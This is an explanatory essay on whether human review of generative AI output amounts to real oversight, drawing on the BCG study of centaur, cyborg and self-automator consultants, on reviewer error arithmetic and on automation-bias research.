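# Centaurs, cyborgs and self-automators: how people work with AI, and whether human review supervises its output

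## What does it mean to put a person in the loop?

Generative AI is software that produces new material, such as text, computer code and images, in response to requests in ordinary language. Most systems office workers use are large language models, which write by predicting what comes next, based on patterns in a huge body of existing text. People use them to draft reports, summarize contracts, write code and pull figures out of documents. Some people, called centaurs, give the AI a few chosen subtasks. Cyborgs work with it throughout, and self-automators give it the whole job.

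AI output is sometimes wrong, and the standard remedy is to put a "human in the loop", someone who reviews, edits or approves the output before it takes effect. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to three older fields, each of which gave the human a different role. In aviation, the human had to prevent accidental harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human had to authorize consequential actions. In machine learning, the human supplied labels and corrections for the system to learn from. A company that promises a human in the loop today could mean any of these roles, some of which do nothing to catch a wrong figure in a report.

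### Why the errors are hard to see

Older automated systems mostly gave a single output, such as a risk score, and the overseer had to judge whether it was correct. Generative AI produces long documents and programs that, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, often have no single correct answer to check against. Errors are also hard to notice because a language model can write an invented figure (usually called a hallucination) as smoothly as a real one, whereas a person who is bluffing tends to get vague. Readers then rely on surface features. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

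The errors are also irregular. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on editing work from 52 professional fields. To check the work without an answer key, they asked models to make a change and then reverse it. For example, a model would split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one. A perfect model would return the original ledger. After ten round trips, the three leading models had corrupted a quarter of the content on average.

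Those models date from early 2026 and developers have released stronger ones since, so the 25% is not a reliable figure for today's models. The pattern of errors matters more for a reviewer. The errors were "sparse but severe", and how much damage they did in each field was hard to predict. 17 of the 19 models handled Python code without loss, while earnings statements and music notation went badly. Researchers call this uneven boundary between what AI does well and badly the jagged frontier. Because of it, a reviewer who has seen a model do well on several tasks can't infer much about how it will do on a different one.

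Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States and found high awareness that generative AI makes mistakes. Many respondents said they check its output, for instance against other sources online. But people can know that AI makes mistakes without knowing which sentence is wrong, and a survey of this kind can't show how many errors they find by checking.

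### Five jobs under one name

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who has to write one page of figures from three companies' filings. The job takes an hour and a half without help, but an AI model supplies a draft. What might a person in the loop do with it?

The person might edit the AI's output by reordering the points, fixing the tone or cutting a paragraph. Editing involves close reading, but an editor can improve every sentence and still leave a wrong revenue figure uncorrected.

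The person in the loop might check the draft by comparing it with the filings. In Lijo's example, one analyst does this, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. Another reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. Both analysts were in the loop, so a firm that records only whether somebody reviewed the brief would record the same result for each. A firm that also records time would prefer the analyst who missed the errors.

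A person in the loop might approve the AI's output. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare an approval requirement to a gate, where nothing happens until the person agrees, and a veto to a switch, where the output takes effect unless the person steps in. They would call a person with a veto "on" the loop rather than in it. On their account, a mandatory sign-off is a gate however routine it has become, so a person can have the power to halt the whole process, and use it every day, without reading anything.

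The person might handle exceptions, while the system deals with ordinary cases. The person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls handover. If the person sees only the briefs that the software flags, they never see a brief in which the software gave a wrong number with high confidence.

Finally, they might take responsibility. *A-SAW* (2026) describes a procedure in which AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions with software tools) draft software design documents. Each document's information table lists the agent that generated it until an expert has reviewed the document. In production use, the practitioner's name replaces the agent's, and "signing is what transfers responsibility". The procedure also lists what the signing architect must validate, including the accuracy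 of the diagrams and the reasons for each decision, but many procedures could require a signature without such a list.

One person often does several of these jobs at once, which is partly why the phrase is so loose. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine reasons a regulator might want a person in an automated decision, including to correct errors, serve as a backstop in an emergency, give reasons to those affected, protect their dignity, bear the liability, slow things down, or keep a job. They complain that policymakers rarely specify which they want. The complaint seems fair, because success means something different in each case, and a person can bear the liability without ever catching a mistake.

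### Nominal and meaningful oversight

Nominal oversight is review that exists on paper or as a step in a process, whether or not it changes any outcome. Meaningful oversight is review by someone with the information, competence, time and authority to detect errors and change the outcome. Other writers make much the same distinction in different terms. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, distinguishes ceremonial sign-off from substantive review, and *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot, in practice, judge independently.

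Human oversight is only nominal if any one of its conditions is missing. An analyst can't check the figures in a brief without access to the filings, the ability to read a balance sheet, and enough time, which someone with forty briefs to review before lunch doesn't have. The analyst also needs the authority to stop the brief, which is the easiest condition to overlook. Without it, a manager can send the brief even after the analyst has found and reported an error. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* adds incentives and organizational protection to these conditions, which makes sense because stopping an output usually has a downside for someone.

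The two kinds of oversight can look identical from the outside, because both leave a signature and both may show a very high approval rate. A reviewer who approves everything might not be checking the work, or might have received only good work. Someone would have to know which outputs were wrong to tell the difference.

Occasionally there is evidence of how well human review works. Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system, MIDAS, that accused people of benefit fraud and began to seize their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit put the system's error rate at 93%, and that with a human reviewer 44% of the fraud allegations were wrong. Because this wasn't an experiment, the cases that people reviewed may have differed from the rest. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that human review reduced errors but was still poor oversight, since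 nearly half of the reviewed accusations were false.

That is a reason to judge oversight by its results as well as its conditions. Gaube and colleagues measure its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They also warn that overseers can introduce inaccuracies and biases of their own. Discussions of the human in the loop tend to skip this second point, though it matters a good deal when working out how much oversight reduces harm overall.

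### Review as error detection

A reviewer can fail in two directions. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, who had people review suggested emissions figures from company reports, call them undercorrection (overlooking a mistake) and overcorrection (changing a suggestion that was right). Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong. Let *d* be the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer detects and corrects, and let *f* be the overcorrection rate, the share of right outputs that the reviewer makes wrong. A share 1 − *d* of the wrong outputs slips through, and a share *f* of the right ones gets spoiled, so:

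errors after review = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without review, the error rate would be *e*. Review therefore reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more outputs than they spoil, that is, if *e·d* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs from each of two AI systems and, for both, catches 60% of the errors and spoils 5% of the correct outputs.

| Per 1,000 outputs | AI wrong 10% of the time | AI wrong 2% of the time |
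|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs the reviewer misses | 40 | 8 |
| Right outputs the reviewer spoils | 45 | 49 |
| Wrong after review | 85 (8.5%) | 57 (5.7%) |

With the weaker system, review cuts the error rate from 10% to 8.5%. With the better one, it raises the rate from 2% to 5.7%. The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, but the better system leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil. Review lowers the error rate only when the AI's own error rate is above *f*/(*d* + *f*), which is about 7.7% for this reviewer. Even a reviewer who caught every error from the better system, but still spoiled 5% of its correct outputs, would leave an error rate of 4.9%, more than double the system's own 2%.

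Are numbers like these realistic? In a test of *EduPanel* (2026), an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted and disagreed with 10% of the correct outputs. If every false alarm had led to a bad change, review would have reduced errors overall only when the AI was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time. Assuming that every false alarm leads to a change is a strong assumption, because an expert who disagrees with an output may not alter it.

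AI reviewers face the same trade-off. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers detected more errors than any other reviewer tested, but accuracy did not improve significantly, partly because the model also rejected 35% of the correct answers. A reviewer from a different model family detected fewer errors but produced the only significant gain in accuracy.

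The size of *f* must depend on the work. Lijo's model of checking leaves it out. In this model, errors slip through at the rate *e*(1 − *d*), and the catch rate rises with the minutes spent. If a defect takes five minutes to find on average, five minutes of checking will find about 63% of defects and ten minutes about 86%. Review takes time but can never make the work worse. That is plausible for figures in a filing, where the reviewer can look up the right answer, but much less plausible for a legal argument or a diagnosis, where a confident reviewer can talk themselves out of a correct answer.

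The formula also assumes that the reviewer fixes every caught error correctly. Suppose that in the 10% case, a quarter of the 60 caught errors are still wrong after the attempted repair. Then 55 of the original errors remain and the reviewer has spoiled 45 right outputs, so the total is back to 100 and the review has brought no net benefit. The *EduPanel* experts give some reason to worry about this, because they often recognized a bad output but left their own rating unchanged. The formula also counts every error as equal, so a reviewer who catches only the most serious errors could be well worth having despite a poor score.

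### What older research on automation found

In the table, the catch rate stays at 60% as the AI system improves. In practice it probably falls, for a reason people understood long before they began supervising language models.

Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial plants and flight decks in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers automate what they can and leave the human operator with whatever remains, chiefly monitoring the system and taking over when it goes wrong. People are badly suited to the monitoring. Laboratory vigilance studies had found that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A deeper difficulty is that the owners installed the automatic system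 because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" where human judgment was inadequate to begin with.

Unlike a dial, a document stays the same, and a reviewer can reread it at their own pace, so the half-hour limit doesn't carry over directly. The problem of looking for rare errors in a long run of good work does carry over. Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring effectively once a system had performed acceptably for a long time. If reviewers of AI output behave the same way, a more accurate system makes fewer errors but also makes reviewers less likely to catch those that remain.

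Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments that followed and separated two effects. Complacency is a lapse in monitoring that occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion instead of checking and judging for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem the system didn't flag, and errors of commission, where they follow wrong advice. Both effects occurred in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

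This evidence comes from systems much simpler than a language model, so we can't use it to estimate what share of errors reviewers catch in AI-written briefs. It does cast doubt on two popular remedies, using expert reviewers and telling reviewers to be careful. Complacency sets in when reviewers have other work to do at the same time, as office workers usually do.

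## What are the centaur, cyborg and self-automator modes?

"Centaur", "cyborg" and "self-automator" are names for three ways of deciding how much of a job to hand over to AI. They come from research on management consultants, which drew on terms from chess. The pilots and plant operators in the older research had little say in this decision because designers had made it beforehand. An office worker with a language model decides alone, often from one request to the next, and usually nobody else knows what they chose.

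### From chess teams to consultants

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, in which both players could consult a chess program. Kasparov (2010) described the aim in *The Chess Master and the Computer* as "a synthesis of the best of man and machine".

The idea became famous in 2005, when the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that any combination of people and computers could enter. Two American amateurs with three computers beat several groups of strong grandmasters. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives the amateurs' ratings as 1685 and 1398, while grandmasters are usually rated around 2500 or higher. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into a position. Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition*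 (2010) reproduces his conclusion that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

Players called such a team a centaur, after the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a university web page about the tournaments, treats the name as common usage, and ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* mentions a "German centaur team". The word was later used outside chess. In 2016 Robert Work, the US deputy defense secretary, argued for centaur weapons systems, which would combine AI with human control. *Effective Generative AI* (2024), which recounts his argument, extends the term to software that incorporates human intuition, and gives large language models as an example. In the research on consultants, "centaur" refers only to the human in the team.

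That research began with *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), a working paper on experiments with 758 employees of Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The paper mainly measured how access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, changed the speed and quality of their work. For one task, the researchers designed a business case that GPT-4 would get wrong. Among consultants who used the AI and still got the case right, they saw two patterns. Centaurs divided the work between themselves and the AI according to who was better at each part. Cyborgs mixed their own work with the AI's in much smaller pieces, for example by starting a sentence for the AI to complete.

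People had used "centaur chess" and "cyborg chess" for the same thing, so the distinction between centaurs and cyborgs was new. It also fits the history of chess poorly, because the amateurs who won in 2005 by coaching their computers through position after position look more like cyborgs under the consultants' definitions.

The 2023 paper didn't describe self-automators, probably because the researchers started from people who had succeeded on a case that GPT-4 got wrong. A consultant who pasted in the case and submitted the AI's answer would rarely have been among them. The abstract of the later journal version, also called *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, doesn't mention centaurs or cyborgs, and by then a separate paper covered the modes.

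### How the study sorted people

In December 2025 Steven Randazzo and six of the 2023 paper's authors published *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators*. It covers the 244 consultants who worked on the hard case with AI, including those who got it wrong.

In the task, as Walsh describes it in *3 ways to use AI*, a consultant had to write a memo to the chief executive of a fictional company, recommending which of its three brands to invest in. The consultant had business data and interview notes. Dell'Acqua and colleagues explain that the interviews held details that changed the answer, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything necessary. Consultants had up to an hour.

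The consultants used GPT-4 through a company platform that recorded and time-stamped every exchange. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly 5,000 interactions, about 20 per person. The researchers could see from these logs what each consultant handed over to GPT-4, in what order, and whether they questioned its answers. Follow-up interviews added the consultants' own explanations. The researchers did not tell anyone which mode to use, so the categories describe how people chose to work.

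To make sense of the patterns, the researchers asked who selects what needs to be done and who decides how it gets done. BCG had set the overall task, so "what" has to mean the steps within it, such as which figures to compare or whether the interviews matter. "How" means carrying out those steps, such as running the comparison or wording the paragraph. The two questions produce a grid of four cells.

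| | Human decides how | AI largely decides how |
|---|---|---|
| **Human selects what** | Centaur (14%) | Cyborg (60%) |
| **AI selects what** | Nobody in the study | Self-automator (27%) |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

A consultant in the empty cell would let the AI choose the steps and then carry them out personally. Somebody could have asked GPT-4 for a work plan and followed it in Excel, but apparently nobody worked that way. Candelon and colleagues' explanation is that professionals who give up control over what to work on tend to give up control over how to do it too. That may be true of consultants using a chat window, but it isn't true of work in general, since a delivery driver whose software picks the stops and their order still does all the driving.

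### What each mode looks like

Centaurs were the smallest group, about 34 people. They used the AI mainly to get general information about the industry, learn about methods, and polish text they had already written. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a centaur who asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate from 2013 to 2017. GPT-4 supplied the formula, and the consultant did the calculation in Excel.

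GPT-4 could have attempted this calculation too, but doing it in Excel changes what there is to check. Anyone can look up the formula for annual growth, which is (end value ÷ start value)^(1/years) − 1. The easy mistake is to count 2013 to 2017 as five years when it contains only four years of growth. For a market that grew from $100 million to $146 million, that mistake gives about 8% a year instead of 10%. A consultant who types the numbers into Excel has to choose the number of years, while one who receives only the finished figure may never think about it.

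Centaurs also delegated larger pieces of work. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe a consultant who worked out the recommendation and its supporting facts alone, then asked GPT-4 to write them up as a memo to the chief executive. The AI wrote most of the prose, but the consultant was still a centaur because the consultant had done the analysis and made the decision.

Cyborgs, about 146 people, used the AI at every stage. Dell'Acqua and colleagues list eleven cyborg practices. Some steer the AI, for instance by giving it examples of a correct answer, breaking a task into steps, or adding data and rerunning the analysis. Others challenge it, as when a cyborg points out a contradiction, demands the logic behind a recommendation, or disagrees and asks for another attempt. One consultant had GPT-4 edit its previous answer, then told it to "act as a consultant in the answering of the question".

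Cyborgs' constant back-and-forth with the AI doesn't necessarily make them good at catching errors. One of their practices, "validating", meant asking the AI to check its own inputs, analysis and output. That can turn up mistakes, but it's a weak check, because whatever led the model to misread the interviews the first time may do so again. Candelon and colleagues report that GPT-4's confident justifications sometimes persuaded cyborgs to accept wrong answers, and that centaurs were the most accurate group.

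Self-automators, about 66 people, did the whole job in one or two exchanges with the AI. Typically, they copied all of the data and the instructions into a single prompt and submitted the answer. According to the Harvard summary, 44% of them changed nothing and the rest made only superficial edits. So around 29 of the 244 consultants, or one in eight, handed in exactly what the AI had written.

The name "self-automator" is partly a warning. Hila Lifshitz, one of the study's authors, told Walsh that the team chose it because people who work this way may, over time, automate their own jobs. The researchers accept that full delegation can make sense for routine, low-risk work, but advising a chief executive on where to invest is neither routine nor low-risk.

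All three groups would count as humans in the loop, because a person always stood between GPT-4 and the memo's recipient. This is Candelon and colleagues' main objection to the phrase "human in the loop". A firm that requires only "human oversight" permits all three ways of working.

### How far to trust the scheme

The distinction between the modes seems useful to me as a description, but the percentages deserve much less trust. — 

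They rest on one firm, one task and an hour's work.

Only 34 of the 244 consultants were centaurs, so each one accounts for about three percentage points in any result about that group. If 80% of centaurs got the case right, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way. The 14% share is more precise, but even if the 244 were a random sample of consultants, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 10% to 18%.

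BCG hires about 1% of applicants, and the consultants in the study knew that researchers were watching and that good work could affect their bonuses. Lifshitz thinks the 27% may therefore understate how common self-automation is elsewhere. This is plausible, since people with less at stake have less reason to be careful.

Training may also have affected the share of participants in each mode. Candelon and colleagues write that participants received no differing instructions about how to work with the AI. But in the journal version of the parent experiment, 125 of the AI users on this case received an overview of prompting and 119 did not. The overview included videos and documents illustrating effective ways to use the tool, which sounds a lot like instruction about how to work with it. In the experiment's other set of tasks, on inventing and marketing a shoe, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found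 that consultants with this training copied more of GPT-4's text into their answers.

The April 2023 version of GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might well solve the case from a single prompt. The definitions would still apply, because they concern who controls the work, not how good the AI is. But it would change how much people lose by self-automating, and probably how many choose to do it.

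People can also switch modes. Dell'Acqua and colleagues analyzed individual subtasks and noted that the same person might act as a centaur on one kind of task and a cyborg on another. The Harvard summary ends by recommending this flexibility. The 60% of consultants who worked as cyborgs on this case may therefore work differently on other tasks. *Interesting Reads This Week* (On EdTech, 2026) treats the modes as archetypes rather than rigid categories, which seems right, and the 2023 paper placed centaurs and cyborgs along a spectrum.

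A more serious problem for anyone interested in oversight is that the modes don't directly measure checking. Lijo's careful analyst had the AI write the whole draft and made few changes, so by those two signs the analyst was a self-automator. Yet this analyst checked the draft against the filings and was the one who caught the errors. Chat logs can't be used to tell who checked, because they don't record a consultant rereading the interview notes in another window.

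Dell'Acqua and colleagues scored how much of GPT-4's text survived in the answers to the shoe tasks, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect copy. The most common average score was about 0.87, which a person could get by changing a few words. They warn that this doesn't prove people had stopped thinking, since some may have spent many prompts improving the text before they copied it. Candelon and colleagues make the same point about firms that track how often employees edit AI output. A cyborg who accepts a much-revised answer can look identical to a self-automator who accepts the first one.

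### Other ways to divide the work

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a different scheme, summarized in *Three modes of working with LLMs in higher education* (Carrigan, 2025). In automation, a person outsources a task to the model. In augmentation, the person works with the model as a thinking partner. In agency, the model pursues a goal with some independence.

Self-automators clearly belong under automation and cyborgs under augmentation, but centaurs are harder to place. The consultant who asked GPT-4 for a growth formula was looking something up, which isn't quite either. The consultant who had it write up a finished analysis had done all of the analysis alone, but anyone who saw only that exchange would call it automation. You can't recognize a centaur without seeing the work done outside the chat, so a count of automated and augmented exchanges can't be converted into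 shares of centaurs, cyborgs and self-automators.

Anthropic's scheme has the advantage of classifying each use of AI separately, so it doesn't suggest that anyone is permanently one type of worker. Carrigan thinks augmentation offers academics the most, but worries that the pressures of academic work pull them toward automation. The BCG study provides little evidence about such pressures, because all of its participants had the same task and time limit.

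*Organizing Around AI*, an interview study of engineers and managers, divides AI use by the kind of work involved. In "core task augmentation", AI helps with the tasks that define someone's job and that people can verify. In "meta-work automation", it takes over the summarizing, sorting and template-filling around those tasks. The three modes don't make this distinction. An engineer who hands every meeting summary to an AI but personally writes all the important code is a self-automator for the summaries, and few employers would object to that.

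### Do the modes still fit AI agents?

The BCG consultants used a chatbot that answered when they wrote to it, whereas an AI agent chooses many of its own steps. By the study's two questions, most people who use agents are self-automators from the start, because the agent selects much of what to do and nearly all of how to do it.

Some people who delegate everything to AI will behave like self-automators and accept whatever arrives. Others might write a detailed specification, set tests that the result must pass, and send back work that fails. The scheme has no name for this second group. They don't do the core work themselves, as centaurs do, or work in continuous exchange with the AI, as cyborgs do, and they don't simply accept the result, as self-automators do.

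Chess went through a similar change. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of research on chess, describes how direct cooperation between a player's judgment and a machine's calculation can develop into "human orchestration of increasingly autonomous artificial capabilities". The person's contribution can move elsewhere as the machine improves, but it may also disappear. Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, reports that centaurs outperformed the best humans and the best machines in the tournaments of 2005 to 2008, but that a chess engine won a large freestyle event in 2017 and the best centaur came third.

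Agents may fill the empty cell, in which the AI chooses what to do and the human does it. For example, an agent might plan a project and then ask a person to phone a supplier or log in to a system the agent can't reach.

The two questions therefore still work for agents when applied to each stage of a job rather than to the worker as a whole. Assessing oversight requires a third question, about who checks the result and against what, which the BCG scheme covers only indirectly. Chatbot users who delegated less tended to stay closer to the evidence, so their mode gave some hint of the answer. But two people can delegate the same job to an agent and differ only in whether they open the files afterward.

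## Which mode gives better results, and what happens to workers' skills?

In the BCG study, centaurs reached the right recommendation most often and self-automators wrote the least persuasive memos. These results come from a single task, though, which the researchers designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. On the other tasks in their experiment, consultants who had GPT-4 worked faster and did better than those who didn't.

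### What access to AI did to the consultants' work

Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran the experiment in 2023, and *Organization Science* published it in March 2026. They randomly assigned 758 consultants to one of two kinds of task. Everyone first did a similar task without AI as a baseline. For the main task, the researchers randomly assigned each consultant to one of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with the short overview of prompting.

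About half of the consultants (385) had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. The work came in 18 parts, such as listing at least ten ideas, dividing the market into segments, and writing a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do such work well from simple prompts, so this task was inside the jagged frontier. The other 373 consultants worked on the brand case, which was outside it.

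| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoe tasks** | | | |
| Tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Time to reach the last question | 84 min | 61 min | 65 min |
| Quality score (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| **Brand case** | | | |
| Right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Time taken | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| Coherence score (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Taking the two AI groups together, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the shoe tasks than consultants without AI (about 92% rather than 82%), worked 25.1% faster, and got quality scores about 32% higher.

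Because fluent writing can impress graders, the researchers allowed for spelling and grammar mistakes, and the gains hardly changed. They also had design students with experience of footwear regrade the answers without knowing who had used AI, and the gains were somewhat larger. When the students judged only how creative each shoe idea was, the gain shrank to between 12% and 14%.

Weaker consultants seemed to benefit most from AI. Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that those in the lower half at baseline improved by 31% with AI, and those in the upper half by 11%. These figures compare people's scores on the main task with their own scores on the first task. Part of the difference is probably regression to the mean, because people who did unusually badly on the first task would tend to improve on the second with or without AI.

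### The case that GPT-4 got wrong

The brand case was misleading because the spreadsheet alone seemed to give the answer, but the interviews changed it. In a hypothetical example, a spreadsheet might show one brand growing fastest, while a manager says in an interview that the growth came from a clearance sale.

GPT-4 could read both documents if a consultant pasted them in. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, it processed the numbers correctly but missed the crucial point in the interviews. A consultant could therefore have confirmed that all of its calculations were right and still sent the chief executive the wrong advice.

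Without AI, 84.5% of consultants recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the overview. On average, the two AI groups scored 19 percentage points lower than the group without AI. The paper's abstract describes AI users as "19% less likely" to be right, but the relative fall is about 23%. The share of wrong answers more than doubled, from 15.5% to about 35%.

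Because access to GPT-4 was assigned at random, we can be fairly confident that it caused the fall. It's less clear that the overview did further harm, since the difference between the two AI groups was statistically significant only at the 10% level. But there is no sign that learning about prompting helped people notice when GPT-4 was wrong. Consultants who received the overview also finished sooner, taking an average of 26 of the 60 minutes allowed, although BCG doesn't reward people for finishing early.

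The most worrying result for anyone who reviews other people's work is that AI made wrong memos seem more coherent. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had BCG consultants and business students rate how clear and persuasive each memo was, without telling them which brand was right. Among consultants without AI, right memos averaged about 6.0 and wrong ones about 5.3. AI raised the scores of wrong memos by 1.4 to 1.8 points, to around 7. A manager who judged memos by the quality of their argument would therefore have tended to prefer a wrong memo written with AI to a right one written without it. AI also raised the scores of right memos. The estimates for wrong memos are rough, because only about 20 of the consultants without AI got the case wrong.

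We can't infer from one case how often AI misleads consultants, particularly when the researchers chose a case where it would. The 19-point fall is an estimate of the damage when the AI is wrong and its users have no warning.

### Accuracy and persuasiveness in each mode

Candelon and colleagues report that among the 244 consultants who had GPT-4 for the brand case, centaurs were more accurate than both cyborgs and self-automators. Walsh writes that centaurs and cyborgs were roughly equal in persuasiveness, and that self-automators were less persuasive.

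Both accounts rank the groups without giving their scores, but the main experiment's results limit what those scores could be. About 159 of the 244 consultants, or 65%, got the case right. Since centaurs did best, the other 210 consultants, the cyborgs and self-automators, averaged at most 65%. Even if all 34 centaurs were right, the others averaged about 60%. Together, cyborgs and self-automators therefore did at least 19 points worse than consultants who had no AI.

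The centaurs' accuracy could be anywhere from just above 65% to 100%. For them to match the consultants who worked without AI, 29 of the 34 centaurs would have had to be right. They plausibly came close, because they didn't rely on GPT-4 for the part of the job that it got wrong.

This also means the ranking may not hold on other tasks. The study compared the modes only on the brand case, where consultants who relied more on GPT-4 were more exposed to a wrong answer. On the shoe tasks, GPT-4 was good at nearly everything, and a consultant who asked it only for a few formulas would have given up much of the benefit.

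The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard advises leaders to recommend the centaur mode when errors would have serious consequences, and the cyborg mode for persuasion and generating ideas. The results are consistent with the advice about errors but don't support the advice about persuasion, because centaurs were about as persuasive as cyborgs.

The best mode may also depend on the model. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models did work tasks alone with how well they assisted on those tasks. On five of the seven tasks, the model that did the work best was not the best assistant. A firm that picks a model by how well it completes whole jobs may therefore not get the best one for its centaurs, even if the model suits its self-automators.

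### Did working as a centaur make people accurate?

The experiment assigned access to GPT-4 at random, but the consultants chose how to use it, which creates a selection problem. People who choose to work as centaurs may differ from people who hand over the whole job in ways that would affect their accuracy whatever mode they used.

Centaurs could get better results than self-automators even if the mode had no effect. Suppose strong consultants get the case right 80% of the time and weaker ones 50%, however they use the AI. If 70% of centaurs but only 30% of self-automators are strong consultants, centaurs will be right 71% of the time and self-automators 59%. Despite this 12-point gap, nobody would do better by switching modes.

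Such differences probably existed. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that consultants who had got the first task right, without AI, were about 11 percentage points more likely to get the brand case right. Those who had been at BCG for a year or less were about 12 points less likely to get it right. If experienced consultants were also more inclined to do their own analysis, centaurs would have done better even if their way of working made no difference. Comparing only people with the same experience and the same result on the first task would help, but it couldn't remove differences in motivation or in how carefully people read the interviews.

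Cause and effect could also run the other way, with solving the problem leading people to work like centaurs. A consultant who reads the interviews first and spots the important detail already knows the answer and needs GPT-4 for little except polishing the memo, so this person looks like a centaur in the chat logs. Someone who can't see the answer has more reason to keep asking GPT-4 questions.

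I still think the mode probably matters. Access to GPT-4 clearly made people less accurate on this case, and the most obvious explanation is that they asked it for a recommendation and believed the reply. Centaurs mostly didn't ask for one. But this study doesn't show how much a self-automator would improve by working as a centaur. To find out, researchers would have to assign the modes at random, for example by letting some consultants ask only about methods and background while others paste in the whole case. Some consultants assigned to the centaur mode would be weaker analysts than those who chose it, and might do no better alone than GPT-4 did.

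### Did the consultants learn anything?

Candelon and colleagues claim that centaurs deepened their knowledge of business ("upskilling"), while cyborgs kept the business knowledge they had and learned how to work with AI ("newskilling"). Self-automators, they write, developed neither kind of knowledge ("no skilling").

The evidence for this consists of chat logs and follow-up interviews. Neither Candelon and colleagues nor Walsh mentions testing what consultants knew before and after. The logs can show that a centaur asked for the formula for annual growth, but not whether they could recall it a month later. They can also show that a cyborg tried several ways of prompting, but not whether the cyborg already knew them. The interviews are more useful for understanding motives than for measuring learning, because people are poor judges of how much they have learned, especially after a single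 hour. Walsh reports that centaurs limited their use of AI partly to avoid relying on it too much, and the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard adds that some felt uneasy about taking credit for the AI's work.

The claim about self-automators is the easiest to believe, because someone who pastes in a case and submits the reply has done little they could learn from. But failing to gain a skill in an hour is different from losing one. Candelon and colleagues' warning that firms may be "hollowing out" their own expertise is a prediction about years of such work, and testing it requires measuring what people can do without the AI.

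### Fractions and reading without the AI

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In two of them, people solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Roughly half had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and get a correct reply. The researchers removed the AI without warning before the last three problems. The other experiment used the same design with reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, a US college entrance test.

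| Last three problems, with no AI for anyone | Solved by people who had had AI | Solved by people who had not | Skipped by people who had had AI | Skipped by people who had not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people analyzed) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large gap in the first experiment is partly an artifact of how the researchers screened participants. To make sure that everyone could do basic fractions, they excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with GPT-5 could pass by copying its answers, so weak participants stayed in the AI group and were removed from the comparison group, which accounted for 43 of the 49 exclusions. When the researchers repeated the experiment, they tested everyone before anybody had AI. The gap fell from 17 points to 6,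 and the smaller figure is the better estimate.

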